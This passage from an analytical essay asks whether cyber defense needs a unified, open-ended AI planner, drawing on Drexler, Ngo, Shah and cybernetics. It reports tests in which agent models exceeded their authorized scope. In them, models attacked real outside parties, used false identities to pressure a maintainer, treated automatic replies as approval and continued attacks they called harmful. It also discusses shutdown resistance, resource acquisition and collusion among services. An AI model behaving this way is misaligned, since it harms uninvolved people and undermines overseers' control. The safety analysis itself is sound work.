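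A utility that starts with a shared picture could end up with a unified planner after a few steps, each taken for a sensible reason. At first, the system sends alerts and each domain decides how to respond. But even perfect alerts can leave every domain waiting, as the two-defense example shows, and this gives the utility a reason to go further.

A playbook is the next step. Pynadath and Tambe note that many systems avoid the hard computation by having experts write the plans, so the software only has to coordinate the team members as they carry them out. Even this limited coordination requires some judgment, such as when to announce that a task is over. Suppose the contractor confirms by phone that everything was innocent, and the identity defense unlocks his account. Unless somebody tells the plant's staff, they may keep the pumps on manual unnecessarily.

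STEAM, Tambe's earlier teamwork program, sends such a message if the probability of a mix-up multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the loss from sending the message. If there is a 40% chance that the plant won't find out by itself, and needless manual operation causes a loss of 15, the message is worth sending whenever sending it causes a loss of less than 6. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to send too many messages in a wide range of settings. Working out exactly when to send a message takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a rough rule is often more practical.

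Playbooks fail when an attack doesn't match any entry, or when it matches several that call for conflicting actions. The utility might then install a planner that can only choose among the five actions each defense already has. People open an incident, and the planner's authority ends after six hours. A computer that evaluates a million joint responses per second could compare all 9,765,625 in about ten seconds. The planner can find combinations that nobody thought of, but this also means that nobody has read its response before it takes effect.

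Both limits are necessary. If the menu includes locking every account in the company, a planner that considers only the next six hours may choose it, because it doesn't count the work lost over the following week. The end point also has to be a fixed clock time. Software that makes a new six-hour plan every hour never reaches its end point, so its authority becomes permanent even though each plan is short.

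An intruder who learns about the six-hour limit can wait seven hours. The managers may respond by extending the limit, and then letting the planner keep notes from one incident to the next so that it recognizes him when he returns. Later they may add actions to the menu and stop opening incidents by hand. The result is a standing unified planner with an instruction like "keep this utility safe". Drexler himself sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and these steps illustrate his point because no single one would alarm a busy security team.

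Moving from a playbook to a planner with limits mainly increases the risk of accidents, because the software can combine permitted actions in harmful ways that its designers didn't foresee. Removing the limits is more serious, because it creates the conditions for the classic fear of a system that gathers power for a lasting aim. Whether an inventive attacker would force a utility to remove them depends on whether the planner's goal has to be open-ended.

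### The overseer

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) argued that the danger in Drexler's model lies in whatever combines the services. He accepted that many individual services could be safely limited, but thought that combining them to perform well on new tasks would itself be difficult and require a broad understanding of the world. He imagined an overseer, a service trained to combine the others for arbitrary tasks. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them.

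He also thought that an overseer would probably need arbitrarily long episodes, the stretches of activity that training scores as a whole. Training that scores a system after an hour doesn't reward it for anything that happens later, while training that scores it after a year can teach it to accept losses now for gains months away. An overseer that carries out and monitors complex plans has to follow them to the end, however long they take. On this view, developers could build every service exactly as Drexler recommends and still end up with a long-term planner in charge of them.

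Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding, as Drexler's translator does. He agreed that an overseer with long-term goals would be dangerous, but said that services in Drexler's model aren't meant to have such goals. He added that people could still monitor the overseer's calls to other services and limit the information each one received. He also accepted a reply Ngo had expected, that the overseer could itself consist of limited services. Ngo answered that a system for arbitrary tasks might still have to work over arbitrarily long periods. They agreed that their main disagreement was about how well such tasks divide into parts.

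In the same exchange, Ngo asked whether a service with a limited objective would seize extra resources if it found that they would help. Shah said it would. He was thinking of a limit on time, and he hoped that a service couldn't find and use very much before its time ran out. This is less reassuring for a defense than for a translator, because a planner at the utility has access to accounts, payments and pumps from the start and can do a lot with them in six hours. This is another reason to limit the menu as well as the time.

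Drexler answers that coordinating tasks is a different job from performing them. Running a chemical plant involves organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but the person who coordinates these departments needs only a little of each department's knowledge. Drexler adds that a single system doing everything would have to reproduce the same division of labor internally, where nobody could see it.

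The two-defense example partly supports him. Whoever wrote the 18% rule used a handful of numbers from the table and didn't need to know how the login software detects a new device or how to run a pump by hand. The identity defense could supply the harm from a needless lock, and the plant defense could supply the harm from needless manual operation. But neither could supply the 130, because that figure depends on how the domains interact when somebody hostile is active in both: an intruder who loses an account will hurry to the pumps. A chemical plant's departments interact too, but usually nobody is searching for the interactions that would do the most harm. The coordinator's specialty is therefore broad when there is an attacker, and Ngo seems to be right on this point.

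His claim about long episodes is less convincing for defense. Choosing one joint response takes a moment, and many incidents end within days. Some last much longer, like the intrusion near Monterrey, which went on from December to February. If a utility trained an overseer on whole intrusions of that length, it would have the long episodes that worried Ngo. It could instead treat a long intrusion as a series of short problems and pass a human-readable log from each one to the next. This approach would probably do worse against an attacker who sacrifices early steps for later ones, but neither Ngo nor Shah had an experiment to show how much worse.

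In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson reads Drexler as arguing that powerful AI is safer if its work comes in many small pieces, often from separate firms, than if it comes in a few big lumps. By this measure, deciding whether to lock the account and switch the pumps is a single lump, because neither choice makes sense without the other, but carrying out those actions is still two separate pieces of work. The utility can centralize the decision and leave each action to the defense that already performs it, along with that defense's own limits and checks.

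Ngo doubted that designers would keep the pieces separate for long. He gave writing his own comments as an example of a task that doesn't divide easily, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He thought that systems that learn their own internal organization would outcompete those in which people specify, or even understand, each module's role. One of Drexler's examples can support either side. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few "experts" chosen from a pool of thousands. The manager has no long-term plan, which fits Drexler's view. But the experts' specialties emerged during training, as Ngo would have predicted, instead of being designed by people.

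Ngo also expected many services to need the same mental abilities, which would make merging them more efficient. Developments since 2019 support at least part of this. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, agrees with much of it but argues that it neglected foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. A utility can now build its identity defense, plant defense and overseer on the same foundation model, with different instructions and permissions for each. The overseer then has broad knowledge before anybody has decided what goal to give it or for how long.

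## Whether an inventive attacker requires an open-ended defender

Each time an intruder plans around the limits on the utility's planner, the managers have a reason to loosen those limits. According to premise 4, defending against an inventive attacker requires both general competence and an open-ended goal, so the managers will keep loosening the limits until none are left. Results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, give good support to the claim about competence. They don't support the claim about goals, although they are easily mistaken for an argument for it.

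### Variety and models

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which he phrased as "only variety can destroy variety". A regulator is meant to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. Suppose that no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each response then produces the target outcome for at most one disturbance, so a regulator with *R* responses can produce it for at most *R* disturbances. If there are *D* disturbances, at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain possible.

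Here is an invented case in which the water utility faces four attacks and has up to four responses.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | Normal supply | Low pressure | No water | Dirty water |
| Attack 2 | Low pressure | Normal supply | Dirty water | No water |
| Attack 3 | No water | Dirty water | Normal supply | Low pressure |
| Attack 4 | Dirty water | No water | Low pressure | Normal supply |

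With only responses A and B, the utility can keep the supply normal against attacks 1 and 2, but attacks 3 and 4 leave the town with no water or dirty water. At least 4/2 = 2 outcomes remain possible. With all four responses, the utility can keep the supply normal against all four attacks. If an attacker invents a fifth attack that none of these responses can counter, the utility again has too little variety in its responses.

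The formula makes the strong assumption that a single response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Disconnecting the pumps from the office network is an exception, because it stops every attack that comes through that network, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Ashby allowed for such responses. If one response can turn up to *k* disturbances into the same outcome, the lower limit falls to *D*/(*kR*). A defender can therefore keep up with an inventive attacker by using broader responses, not only by adding more of them.

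The law takes the desired outcome as given, so a saboteur who wanted the town to have no water could use the same table and arithmetic. A printed list with enough entries would also satisfy the law, but nobody could write one for attacks that don't exist yet. The utility therefore needs something that can work out new responses, which is a matter of competence.

Roger Conant and Ashby went further in a 1970 paper whose title states its claim, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They measured regulation by the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as it becomes less predictable. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Suppose a regulator picks at random between two responses in some state, and overall the two resulting outcomes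 have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, giving an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator chooses the response with the likelier outcome more often, so that the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. A regulator that chooses randomly between responses with different outcomes can always lower the entropy in this way. If the responses have the same outcome, choosing randomly between them makes the regulator more complex without lowering the entropy.

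The proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. "Model" only means that the regulator's response depends on the system's state by a fixed rule, so a thermostat counts as a model of the room. A regulator that gives the same response to every state also counts if that response happens to be best. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success, since a pump that fails every day has a perfectly predictable outcome. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the true state of the system, while the utility sees only traces of what an intruder has done.

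It is still plausible that a good defense needs detailed knowledge of its attackers and its own pumps, for the reasons discussed under intent inference. But neither result gives a reason for a regulator to choose or extend its own aims.

### Four meanings of "open-ended"

Much of Premise 4's persuasiveness comes from the ambiguity of "open-ended", which can describe the situations a defense faces, the means it uses, how long it runs, or the goals it pursues.

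An inventive attacker creates an unlimited range of situations, but a system can handle endless new situations without having an open-ended goal. Drexler's translator, for example, has to handle an unlimited range of texts, and its task still ends when the page is translated.

Attackers provide some evidence that invention doesn't require an open-ended goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a hardened simulation of a company network with no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own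 tools in pursuit of a specific goal, which was to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password.

If a model can invent new techniques for such a narrow purpose, another can presumably invent countermeasures for a purpose like "get this intruder off the contractor's account by six o'clock". The defender's task is harder because he must first detect the intruder and can't choose when the attack starts. The simulated company had no security staff or AI responding to incidents, so the test shows how inventive the attackers were but not how they would perform against an active defense.

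Means are a harder case. Ten defenses with five actions each have nearly ten million joint responses, so a fixed menu can contain a lot of variety. But eventually an attack will arrive that nothing on the menu stops, perhaps because it exploits a flaw that only new software can repair. An engineer could then extend the menu, or a separate service could write the repair and send it to a person for approval, so the planner doesn't need to be able to extend the menu itself. However, relying on someone else takes time, and the delay may be damaging when the attacking software is fast.

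A defense also has to run indefinitely, since attackers don't stop, but its parts don't all have to. A factory can guard its gate every night for fifty years with guards who each work eight-hour shifts. Similarly, the utility can keep its detectors running permanently and start a new planner for each incident, with a log to connect them, although this makes the defense somewhat weaker against a patient attacker.

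The defender's goals may also need to change, because an inventive attacker may do a kind of harm that no one has listed, such as sending customers convincing false notices about contaminated water. If the planner's instructions mention only accounts, payments and pumps, nothing in them directs it to respond. Someone has to decide that public trust is also worth protecting and what the utility would give up for it. This decision about the utility's values rarely has to be made within seconds, so the managers can make it and write new instructions. But they may do so only after the first false notices have gone out, and the utility then bears a loss that a planner free to interpret its own purpose might have prevented.

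So defense has to handle unlimited situations, and the defending organization has to last and to revise its means and ends. Premise 4 assumes that one piece of software has to do all of this, which doesn't follow from the attacker's inventiveness. The stronger argument for relying on one piece of software is the harm from delay, which is premise 5.

### Why a standing goal is dangerous

Someone might accept this and still prefer to tell the planner "keep this utility safe", because that instruction is simpler and covers cases nobody foresaw. The main argument against this instruction concerns convergent instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made that argument before Bostrom, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and also expected systems to resist changes to their goals. Neither assumed that anyone would program these aims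 in.

The argument depends heavily on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose a breach at the utility counts as a loss of 1, and the chance of one is 0.001 per day. An extra administrator's account would let the planner cut this chance to 0.0009, but creating it would annoy the staff, which counts as a one-time loss of 0.01. The account reduces the expected loss by 0.0001 per day. Over six hours, that is 0.000025, so a planner that considers only the next six hours loses by creating the account. A planner that looks more than 100 days ahead gains by creating it, even if it is no more intelligent and gives a breach the same weight.

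More sensors, longer memory and staying switched on all pass the same test. If a breach is more likely when the planner is off, the planner has reason to avoid an hour of maintenance. The argument is weaker if the managers want to replace the planner with a better one that has the same goal, since the utility would then be safer. But a planner told only to prevent breaches would have reason to oppose a replacement that was also told to consider the staff's convenience.

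Resistance to shutdown is harder to recognize as a fault in a defensive system. Intruders often try to disable security software first, so its makers design it to resist being switched off. A manager who suddenly locks the planner out of the pumps looks a lot like an intruder who has stolen the manager's account. The utility wants some resistance to shutdown, so it has to specify separately who can turn the planner off and how they prove who they are.

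### Bounded tasks and endless precautions

Drexler's reply relies on another claim about superintelligence, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Writers usually cite it to warn that a brilliant machine could have a terrible purpose, but Drexler points out that it also weakens the claim that instrumental convergence applies generally. If high intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with goals that give no reason to gather resources, and systems with bounded goals could supply services of every kind.

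Drexler accepts that resource gathering and self-protection can still arise, either as services that people want or as what he calls tropisms, after the way plants grow toward light. A tropism requires no will. Security is an obvious example of an intended service, because customers pay to have their systems protected from interference. Drexler's distinction helps if the protection stays limited to what people asked for, but it doesn't ensure that it will.

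The most serious objection is that a goal can have an end point and still reward unlimited effort. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. After making them, it could never be fully certain that it had counted correctly, so it would keep building better ways to check.

Suppose the utility's planner has to keep an intruder away from the pumps until six o'clock, and its plan has a 10% chance of failing. Each extra precaution halves that chance but never brings it to zero, so if only success counts, another precaution is always worth taking. Telling the planner to stop at a 99% chance of success doesn't fully solve the problem. Four precautions are enough to reach that level, but the instruction still allows a plan with fifty.

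Penalizing effort works better. If success scores 1 and each precaution subtracts 0.001, the sixth precaution is still worthwhile, because it reduces the chance of failure by about 0.0016. The seventh reduces it by only 0.0008, so the planner stops at six, with a remaining chance of failure of about 0.16%. This resembles Drexler's suggestion that developers penalize a system for the computation it uses. But the penalty restrains only the effort it counts, so if a precaution uses another company's computers and the designers left that out, the planner can use them without losing any score.

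A safe task therefore needs limits on means and time as well as a modest target. The six-hour limit ends the work even if the planner would otherwise continue.

### Dividing up police work

Shah addressed a version of this problem when a reader of his summary objected that bounded services couldn't police the world against dangerous AI agents. He answered that watching for broken rules is itself a bounded task. When another reader asked about threats that evade detection, Shah granted that other parts of policing were less clear, but he hoped they could be divided. A job that seems to require goal-directed agency, like "be the police", might be split into smaller tasks, none of which seems to require it.

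The utility could divide the work among four services. One detects unusual events, another estimates the intruder's aim, a third proposes responses, and a fourth checks each proposal against the menu. People open and close the incident. Each service finishes its job in minutes and has no reason to seek more resources for the future.

The whole may still look like an agent, since services that share all their information and one objective can do anything a single controller could do. Real police forces divide their work among patrols, detectives and courts, and as organizations they still ask for more money and wider powers, but they have to ask a legislature that can refuse. Shah's division makes most sense as a way to leave the open-ended part of the job with people who can also refuse. He offered it as a reason for optimism, without an experiment to support it, and Ngo's doubt about how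 well such tasks divide applies here too.

### Agents that exceeded their task

In July 2026, AISI accidentally got some evidence about whether a bounded task keeps a capable agent within bounds. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

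AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions by agents against real people and organizations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are less reliable than they look, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. He refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

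Retrieving one piece of data is a very bounded goal. AISI concludes that the agents did these things to complete the task, which is what the rejoinder to Drexler predicts. They acquired accounts and identities because these might help with the immediate task, and they needed no lasting aim to do so. But none of them tried to break out of the sealed environment or attack AISI's own systems, so the incident is poor evidence for the classic fear of a machine that gathers power for the long term.

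In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models to do this, though some agents exceeded their scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. The software developer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. His criticism of the setup is fair, but the instructions did state a scope, and the agents exceeded it.

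AISI then built a safer test in which other AI models simulated the internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model faces a difficult security challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on. The researchers ran each scenario five times, again without the developer's filters. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did so, but it was tested on fewer scenarios.

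Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often produced this behavior and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Completed attempts fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49, or about 8%. A clear written limit therefore removed most of the problem in the worst scenarios, but not all of it.

Astra also asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs in these ten scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic.

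These figures don't measure how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, because Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to elicit it. Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated and sometimes cited this as its reason for proceeding. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase over earlier models. They still regard the behavior as a violation of the instructions, and in some runs Astra attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

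OpenAI reports nearly the opposite result from its own test. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks without its usual safeguards, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results could be correct. If so, whether a model stays in scope depends heavily on the details of the scenario, and a perfect record in one test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another.

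A follow-up to the July incident suggests why instructions may fail. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the harmful code and edited it to say, in up to 16 ways, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that going ahead would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, again with simulated tools, it went ahead in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

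Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including GPT-5.5, often continued an attack in circumstances where they said continuing would harm real people. These runs began with the attack already under way, which probably explains why GPT-5.5 did worse here than in the scenarios that started earlier. The models' ability to recognize a limit seems partly separate from their ability to obey it.

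### From attackers to defenders

All these models were playing attackers, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to a defense. The models were assigned to break into things and may have treated rules as one more obstacle. A planner instructed to protect people might behave better. But a utility could well build its planner on the same foundation models, and some of the conditions that seem to have caused trouble would be present there too.

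The impossible task is the most worrying. "Keep this utility safe" can never be completed, and a bounded version becomes impossible whenever an attack defeats every response on the menu. The utility in Ashby's table faces this problem when the fifth attack arrives. Its planner might then find that it could stop the intruder by breaking into his computer, or by cutting off another company's server that he was routing his attack through. Both actions are outside its authority, but a planner that pursues only the result has a reason to take them.

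AISI concluded that containment shouldn't depend on whether a model tests its boundaries. For the utility, the menu therefore has to be enforced through the permissions on the planner's accounts, because the planner could ignore a list in its instructions. The clock has to cut off the planner's access after six hours, whether or not the planner has concluded that the incident is over. Astra's treatment of automatic replies also suggests that neither silence nor a generic message should ever count as approval.

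Reading the planner's reasoning would help less than one might hope. Mythos 5's reasoning often included arguments that its targets were simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. They warn that such arguments can mislead a monitor by making a harmful action look acceptable. A defensive planner could similarly conclude, on faulty grounds, that an innocent contractor's computer belonged to the intruder.

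A direct test of premise 4 would put two planners in charge of identical simulated utilities, one with a fixed menu of actions and a time limit, the other with only the instruction to keep the utility safe. Both would face attacks that the menu's designers had never seen. The test would count how many attacks each planner stopped and how often each exceeded its authority. If the unlimited planner stopped many more, and adding to the menu between incidents didn't close the gap, premise 4 would be much better supported. AISI's results can't settle this because no model in its tests was defending anything.

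## Closing gaps without a central planner

Contrary to premises 2 and 3, defenders can close some gaps between the defenses without joining them. Many gaps exist only because one domain accepts whatever another passes to it, and a utility can close some of these by checking what it receives. It can also arrange its equipment so that nobody can do much harm with it, and neither approach requires anyone to work out what an intruder wants.

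### Checking what another domain passes on

The intruder at the water utility started with a telephone call and reached a pump because each domain trusted the one before it. The login system let him in because the help desk had reset the password, and the pump controls accepted his commands because he had logged in. Security engineers have two standard remedies. Under least privilege, each account has only the access its current job requires, so the contractor's account could reach the pumps only while the contractor had a repair to do there. Under independent confirmation, staff check a request through a channel the requester doesn't control.

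The following table applies these remedies to the four steps of the attack, with invented delays.

| Step | Check | What it stops | Delay for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | Call the contractor back on the number in his contract | Everything that depends on his account | 10 minutes |
| Login from a new device | His supervisor confirms the device | Use of the stolen account | 30 minutes |
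| New bank details | Call the supplier on the old number before paying | The theft | 1 day |
| Pump setting | Open work order and approval from the control room | The damage to the water supply | 5 minutes |

The later checks protect less, but they still work if the earlier ones fail. Requiring approval from the control room protects the pump even if the intruder has complete control of the contractor's account. The operator only has to know whether the plant wanted this change, not what happened with the help desk or the bank details. Some information still crosses between domains because the operator has to look up the work order, but answering one yes-or-no question takes much less information than a shared view of all the domains.

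A check helps only if the attacker can't supply the answer himself. The Co-op's attackers got their reset by answering the security questions. Several checks can also share a weakness. Suppose there are three checks between the telephone call and the pump, and an attacker gets past each one 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, he gets past all three 0.1% of the time. But suppose all three use telephone numbers from the same staff directory, and in 5% of attacks he has altered the directory beforehand, which gets him past all of them. His chance of success rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Adding a fourth check that uses the same directory would barely change this, but adding one that doesn't would cut it to about 0.5%.

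Checks also take staff time. With 30 resets a week, ten-minute callbacks take five hours a week. With 200 pump changes, five-minute approvals take almost 17 hours, so the managers will probably want approval only for unusual settings. An intruder could then drain a reservoir by adjusting several pumps slightly, keeping each within its normal range. Checks on single requests can't stop a harmful combination of permitted requests or a malicious contractor with a real work order. Premise 2 still applies to these cases. An operator dealing with a burst main at night may also be unable to wait for approval, though the utility could let anyone on duty return a pump to its last approved setting.

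Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose similar barriers for large networks of AI agents. Each agent registers a role, such as data analyst, which determines what functions and data it can use. An agent that runs code can reach one that holds data only through a "high-friction, monitored gateway". They warn that a capable network could send more requests than people can review. They also worry that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so that customers choose agents without the checks. A help desk faces similar pressure to skip checks if its managers judge it by how quickly it ends calls.

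### Limiting what anyone can do

Checks require somebody to tell good requests from bad ones. Drexler describes a kind of defense that relies less on this judgment. He argues that the world could coexist with superintelligent agents that don't share human values, without correcting their goals, if defenders can keep the agents from acquiring the physical means to do serious harm.

His plan starts with a design competition in which a red team of AI systems invents attacks and a blue team invents defenses. The simulations would use assumptions about what is physically possible that favor the attackers, but would give the defenders far greater resources. People would build the successful defenses before anyone needed them. Continuous surveillance would then establish an upper limit on any untrusted party's threatening physical capabilities, and the defenders would keep enough resources to block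 anything within that limit.

A water tank does something similar on a small scale. If the tank holds 6,000 cubic meters and the town uses 250 an hour, the town has water for 24 hours after the pumps stop. If the staff need six hours to restart the pumps by hand, stopping every pump won't interrupt the supply as long as somebody notices within 18 hours. This is true whether the person who stopped them is a saboteur, a thief creating a distraction or a contractor who pressed the wrong button. But the tank only limits the harm that its designers had in mind. If an intruder contaminates the water, a full tank could supply the town with contaminated water for a day.

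Upper limits are easier to set for physical things than for software. Factories and stocks of material take up space, while anyone can copy a stolen password or the description of a software flaw for free. Drexler points out that some practical operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security guarantees, which he calls unhackable. Such proofs show that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions, for example about the hardware, but they don't help when a help desk gives an intruder a valid password.

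The surveillance also has to be nearly complete. Suppose an attack requires 100 units of some material and the country's industry holds 10,000. If inspectors account for 95% of it, the remaining 500 units are enough for five attacks. They have to account for more than 99% to rule out even one. An upper limit is worthless if it leaves out anything large, whereas an investigator can sometimes infer an attacker's intent from a few good clues. So this approach involves monitoring everyone who could be dangerous, not only suspects. It can be less intrusive in other ways, because inspectors who count materials don't need to read people's messages. Drexler wants limits that are reliable but not overly cautious, since crude security measures might require severe restrictions on what people can own.

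At that scale, combining reports from every domain produces a very large shared body of information, so the plan does more to answer premise 3 than premise 2. The plan reduces the need to infer intent, but somebody still has to decide when to intervene. Drexler wants the security services to be impartial and purely defensive, because countries often respond to a neighbor's weapons by building their own. He also says AI systems could help design and carry out security policy without forming a single agent that maximizes a utility function. That is plausible while people adopt and revise the policy. But a service strong enough to block every threat holds a great deal of authority indefinitely, and he grants that his sketch leaves open difficult questions about law and constitutional order.

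The plan also depends on a head start. Drexler expects highly capable services to exist before dangerous general agents do, which would let defenders prepare without opposition. In support, he argues that the strategic "superpowers" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* are relative, because an agent has one only if its ability far exceeds that of everyone else combined. A superintelligent agent that arrives in a world full of equally capable services has no such advantage. This is a good reply to the fear that one machine will take over the world, but it is less useful to a water utility, which already faces attackers and can't draw on the world's resources. Finding that the blue team wins only when it outspends the red team a hundred to one would be encouraging for a civilization, but a single utility couldn't spend that much.

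### Bargaining under fixed rules

Some responses still require services to act together, such as locking an account and switching the pumps to manual at the same moment. Agreed thresholds can cover the cases that managers foresee. For the rest, the services could bargain under rules that managers set in advance, including which actions are available, how to measure harm, how long bargaining can last and what happens if it fails.

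Suppose the identity defense proposes locking a group of accounts, which it expects to prevent 7 points of harm. The lock would also cause 3 points of harm in the payment defense's domain through late payments and 3 in the plant defense's domain through manual work. A simple program that adds up the reports approves the lock because 7 is more than 6. But if training has taught each defense to reduce losses only in its own domain, the plant defense can avoid its loss by reporting 10 points of harm instead of 3. The reported harm then totals 13, so the program rejects the lock.

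In 1971, the economist Edward Clarke described a remedy in which a participant whose report changes the decision pays for the net harm to the others. If the plant defense exaggerates, it saves itself 3 points, but the others lose the 7 points of protection and save only 3. It therefore pays 4 points and ends up 1 point worse off than if it had been honest. With this charge, honest reporting is each defense's best policy when it acts alone, and nobody has to plan the response centrally.

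The remedy fails if two defenses exaggerate together. If the payment and plant defenses each report a cost of 10, the program rejects the lock, and it would still do so if either report were removed. Because neither report changes the decision by itself, neither defense pays anything, and each saves 3 points.

Tomašev and colleagues would deter this kind of collusion by monitoring the network for suspicious patterns and making agents put up deposits that they lose for misconduct. They also suggest automatically slowing or stopping agents when activity rises abnormally fast. Somebody has to run these safeguards, and they point out that a powerful group, or the network itself, could capture the enforcement system. So even without a central planner, a defense can depend on a central system that an attacker would want to control.

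### When a network acts as one agent

A broader objection to all these designs is that a network of colluding services might behave like a single agent with its own aims, even if none of its parts is a general agent. Drexler replies that rational parts need not add up to a rational whole. For example, three defenses might vote on three responses. The identity defense prefers locking the account, then holding payments, then waiting. The payment defense prefers holding payments, then waiting, then locking. The plant defense prefers waiting, then locking, then holding payments. Each ranking is consistent, but by majority vote the group prefers locking to holding, holding to waiting, and waiting to locking. No utility function can produce that cycle, so the group isn't maximizing anything.

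Drexler adds that a group of services has a different structure from a single agent. A user can deal with its members separately, asking several for competing proposals and others for criticism. The utility's manager could ask the plant defense to find flaws in the identity defense's plan. If he had a unified planner instead, he could only ask it to criticize itself.

A defense has to act and can't keep switching between locking the account and waiting, so its designers will give it a procedure for reaching consistent decisions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such procedures can turn a group into an agent in its own right. Suppose the managers tell the defenses to lock the account only if someone is attacking and a lock would stop the attacker.

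| | Somebody is attacking | A lock would stop him | Lock the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity defense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment defense | Yes | No | No |
| Plant defense | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each defense's judgments are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The group can fix this by voting only on the conditions and drawing the conclusion from the results. It then locks the account, although two of its three members reject that conclusion. Predicting what the group will do therefore requires studying the procedure as well as the members.

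This weakens Drexler's reply, because incoherent services are unlikely to form an agent but also make a poor defense. Still, a group that decides consistently whether to lock one account is a very limited agent. It has no long-term plan and no way to acquire new means, and the managers chose the question it answers. List and Pettit show that a group can be an agent, but not how many of the six properties of a general agent a particular group has.

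Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think a network could become a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents with complementary skills that together can do all the tasks humans can routinely do, though no single agent can do them all. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. A network could become a patchwork AGI suddenly, when somebody installs a better coordinator. It could also do so without any coordinator, as agents find each other and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

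Drexler considers it circular to argue that a diffuse system would decide to become an agent in order to pursue an agent's goals, because only an agent could make that decision. But a patchwork could become an agent without such a decision, since each of its members might look for help with its own task, and each improvement in coordination could have an ordinary commercial reason. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide range of abilities, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. Any joined defense that catches a cross-domain attack already solves a problem no member could solve alone, so the range of its abilities would have to distinguish it from a patchwork general intelligence.

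They also point out that including people in the network doesn't necessarily keep it under human control. If the network sets the objectives and gives people only narrow jobs, it is still a patchwork in a weaker sense. A utility would be in that position if its staff turned valves on instructions from software without knowing why.

### Trained together or connected afterwards

How developers train the parts also affects whether a network behaves like one agent. In joint training, they run the whole network, score the final result and adjust every part to improve that score. The parts can adapt to each other, and a part can learn to do its own job badly if that raises the network's score. In separate training, each part has its own task and score, and the developers connect the parts only after training them.

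The difference matters most for parts that are meant to restrain others. Suppose one service proposes responses and another checks them. Over 100 incidents, ten of the proposals exceed the utility's authority, and eight of those ten would stop an attack. If the developers train both services on the number of attacks stopped, a checker that rejects all ten lowers the joint score by eight. Training will push it towards approving them, even though nobody wanted that. If the developers score the checker separately, on how often it agrees with human auditors, the checker scores best by rejecting all ten.

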